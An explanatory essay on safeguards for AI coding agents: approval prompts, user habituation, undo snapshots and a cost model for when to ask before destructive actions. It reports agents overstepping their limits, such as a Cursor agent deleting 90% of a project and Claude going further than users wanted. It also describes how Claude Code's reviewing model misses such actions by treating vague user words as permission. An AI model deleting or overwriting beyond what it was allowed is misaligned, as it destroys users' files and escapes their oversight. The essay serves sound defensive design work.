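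His father, Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, had made the same observation earlier. As Salon (2000) summarised it, people get so used to questions like "Do you really want to empty your trash?" that they click "OK" even when they should click "Cancel". In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, Platt called confirmation boxes completely ineffective and wrote that he had never seen one stop anybody from making a mistake.

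These arguments concern people who delete things themselves. Someone who clicks "Delete" has already decided, and a confirmation box only makes them decide again. When an agent wants to delete a file, the request may be the first the user hears of it, so they have more reason to read it. But an agent can send hundreds of requests in one session, which gives the user many more chances to form a habit of approving them without reading. Undo can't reverse external effects.

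### How people answer an agent's requests

Claude Code used to ask by default before it edited files or ran most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, but they may have done so because they preferred another approach, so this is weak evidence of how carefully they read a request to run `rm`.

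Many users turn off approval requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Growing trust may explain some of this increase, but people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users and may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start. By June 2026, a quarter of all interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

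Automatic approval played a part in 80 (28%) of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In one, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The 28% figure is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that bypass permission checks, so it isn't obvious that turning off permission requests leads to more accidents. But the comparison is very rough, because the reports cover thirteen products and mostly an earlier period, and some people probably didn't mention their settings.

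Anthropic also ran an experiment on habituation with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

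Aza Raskin's argument predicts this pattern, though the numbers may differ in ordinary use. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have been quicker or less careful than the others to begin with. The requests showed the text of a command, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have refused if a preview had listed the affected files.

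Anthropic published these results to support auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

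### Counting interruptions with YoloFS

If people answer their first few requests more carefully than later ones, a harness can improve their decisions by asking less often. Zhong and colleagues tested whether YoloFS reduces the number of requests, using the 112 single-operation tasks mentioned earlier, in which the file was inside the project, outside it, or behind a symbolic link.

A program acted as the user. It started each agent in a simulated terminal, answered every request with "allow", and chose "don't ask again" where the agent offered it. The researchers counted an interruption whenever the agent couldn't continue without an answer.

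| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Codex | Claude Code | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per task inside the project | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Through a symbolic link | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Tasks completed | 99% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 75% |

Most of the interruptions YoloFS avoids are inside the project, where it stages changes without asking. Codex avoids just as many because its sandbox lets commands write to the project freely, but it doesn't keep the old versions of the files. Two products that interrupt the user equally often can therefore offer very different protection.

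The test measured how often the agents interrupted the user, but not whether a person would have understood the requests. The program approved everything, including anything a careful user would have refused. The count also leaves out the final review before a commit. One review per task would raise the YoloFS figure from 0.4 to 1.4, above the figures for Claude Code and Copilot. In real work, one review covers a whole session, so in a session of 20 tasks it would add only 0.05 per task.

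The Claude Code figure is also out of date for most new users. It comes from tests of version 2.1.45, which by default asked for approval before running most shell commands. Newer versions start in auto mode.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule can help decide whether to ask. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *r* the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked, *L* the loss that remains after any undo, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile if

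*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that would cost $5,000 to recreate. Suppose also that 0.5% of such deletions are wrong, the user catches 30% of the wrong ones when asked, and each interruption costs $0.50 of the user's time. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Without undo, asking saves an average of 0.005 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $7.50 per deletion, which is more than the $0.50 it costs, so the agent should ask.

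If undo works 98% of the time and each restore costs $20 of work, the average loss from a wrong deletion falls to 0.02 × $5,000 + 0.98 × $20, or about $120. Asking then saves only about $0.18, which is less than the interruption costs. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only if undo works less than about 94% of the time.

The same assumptions also show how much each protection contributes:

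| Protection | Average loss per deletion | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25.00 | $0 | $25.00 |
| Asking only | $17.50 | $0.50 | $18.00 |
| Undo only | $0.60 | $0 | $0.60 |
| Both | $0.42 | $0.50 | $0.92 |

Asking alone removes less than a third of the loss because the user misses 70% of the mistakes. For asking to match undo, the user would have to catch more than 99% of them. The table leaves out the cost of storing snapshots, but that would have to exceed $17 per deletion to change the ranking.

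The value of *L* matters a great deal, and it is hard to estimate for family photographs. If their owner would pay $100,000 to get them back, asking first saves about $3 per deletion even with the same undo, so it makes sense to ask first and keep the undo.

The 30% is probably too high for requests that show only a command. With the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, asking about the $5,000 folder without undo saves $3.40. With the 5% that Anthropic found after 50 requests, it saves $1.25. Each needless request makes the user less likely to notice the next dangerous one, so the harness should include this effect in *c*, along with the time it takes to answer.

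Asking the user to approve a command that a good automated check has already approved would rarely add much, at least when the user and the check both see only the command. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those 116. If the agent's mistakes were like the commands in that experiment, asking the user about everything that passed the check would save about $0.14 per deletion.

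Relying on undo can also waste work if the user discovers a mistake late, because the agent may have to repeat everything it built on the wrong step. *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025) presents a method for placing confirmations where they save the most time. In its study, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Most of them (81%) preferred confirmations at chosen points to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study didn't cover lost files, but it is a good reason to include repeated work in *L* when an agent runs for hours.

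### Does undo make people careless?

Cline tells users that, with checkpoints, they can let its coding agent "move fast and roll back" instead of carefully reviewing every change beforehand. It says the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". The obvious objection is that people who believe this will give vaguer instructions, watch less closely and cause more accidents.

In the example of the $5,000 folder, an AI agent's deletions would have to go wrong about 15% of the time, instead of 0.5%, before undo alone cost as much as asking alone.

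The limited data on real users don't suggest a change that large. Anthropic found that as people gained experience with Claude Code, they approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Some were probably watching for mistakes, but others had different reasons. In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The data also don't compare users with and without undo, so they can't settle the question.

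The objection is much stronger when undo doesn't cover the files. Cline's checkpoints cover the project, but 42% of the cases in the 290-report study involved harm outside the project folder. If undo worked for only the other 58%, asking would save about $3.17 per deletion, well above the $0.50 it costs. A user who is used to approving everything in a project may do the same when the agent starts tidying their documents, where there is nothing to roll back to.

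Cline's suggested workflow postpones the review until the final result is ready. If the user skips it then, a recoverable mistake can become permanent.

Approval requests, like undo, can give people a false sense of safety. A user who expects to be asked before anything dangerous happens may stop keeping backups, even though they would fail to spot most dangerous requests.

### Four levels of protection

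The rule above gives a harness four ways to handle a destructive operation, depending on how much of the loss would remain.

| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent snapshot | Undo covers the whole change, and the user would soon notice a mistake | Editing a source file in the project |
| Review afterwards | Undo covers the whole change, but the user could overlook a mistake | Renaming thousands of photographs |
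| Prior approval | Part of the loss would remain after undo | Permanently deleting a file that has no other copy |
| Refusal | Too much risk would remain even after approval | Deleting the home directory or the only backup |

If undo works, asking the user about a single edit usually causes more trouble than it prevents. The agent can rely on a silent snapshot instead, as long as the harness first checks that a usable one exists.

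The 98% in the example assumes that the user notices the mistake in time. Suppose they would otherwise overlook one mistake in ten until the snapshots had expired. If reviewing the deletions afterwards catches 30% of those, it saves about $0.75 per deletion, and one review can cover a whole session. The harness should keep the snapshots until the user has done the review, even past their normal expiry.

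Before asking for approval, the harness should try to make the action reversible, for example by moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. In many cases, it then doesn't need to ask. It should still ask before actions it can't make reversible, including permanent deletions and external effects such as sending an email.

Requests for approval before irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to read. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, according to Anthropic. At that rate, a session with 500 actions would need about four requests. Claude classified the actions, often with little information about the system around the agent. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share may be quite different for an agent that tidies personal folders.

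The agent should refuse a job if the expected loss, even with approval, is greater than the value of having the agent do it. Approval leaves an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, because the user misses some mistakes. For a home directory worth $100,000, the example's values of *p* and *r* leave an expected loss of $350. Having the agent delete the directory is worth less than that, because the user can do it by hand in a minute on the rare occasion when they want to.

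The same calculation gives $17.50 for the $5,000 folder without undo. Most people could delete one folder by hand for less than that, so even if the user approves the deletion, the agent should make a copy first or let the user do it.

### What products do before a permanent deletion

Claude Cowork's "Allow" prompt puts permanent deletion at the third level. This is a sensible default for people who may have no backup and can't read commands, but it leaves several gaps.

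According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the protection doesn't apply to computer use, in which the agent clicks and types in the user's own applications. An agent working this way can delete files outside the folders the user has connected. Anthropic's description of the protection also doesn't mention overwriting. Anthropic writes that in Cowork's "Skip" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask, except for connector tools (links to outside services) that the user has set to "Always ask". A cautious user shouldn't count on a deletion prompt in this mode.

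Claude Code has more detailed rules. In auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent edit most files in the working folder without a check and sends most shell commands to the reviewing model. By default, that model blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. It also blocks a recursive forced deletion if the command contains a variable whose value it can't find in the conversation. This second rule could stop many accidents with wrong paths, but it could miss the earlier `$HOME` example, where the conversation contains a new value for the variable but a new shell has discarded it.

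A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action in a message. No mode automatically approves commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical path, such as the home directory. However, users who bypass permissions can also turn off the approval prompt for these commands, so this protection is weaker than a refusal.

The reviewing model also makes mistakes. It failed to block 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite a shared project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully reads every request may be worse off with auto mode, and advises against relying on it where the stakes are high.

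A different Claude Code setting, `acceptEdits`, fits the four levels badly. It lets the agent run `rm` and `mv` inside the working folder without asking, so that the user can review the changes afterwards. But Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover most changes made by shell commands. If the agent deletes a file that neither its editing tool nor Git has recorded, the user can see that it is gone but can't restore it from either. The harness should save a copy before it runs these commands, or ask first.

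Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, is stricter and refuses to permanently delete files at all. Anthropic also prohibits it from making purchases and creating accounts. Refusing to delete files causes little inconvenience in a browser, where people seldom need an agent to do this. It would be a nuisance in Cowork, which people use to tidy folders, although moving files to the Trash would be enough for most of that work.

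In the forum thread *Cursor may occasionally delete files without permission*, a user reported that the editor's agent had sometimes deleted files, and the reply told them to enable a Cursor setting called "File-deletion protection". The advice came after the loss, which is when many people first learn about such a setting. It would be better to turn the protection on by default and combine it with a snapshot, so that fewer people have a reason to switch it off.
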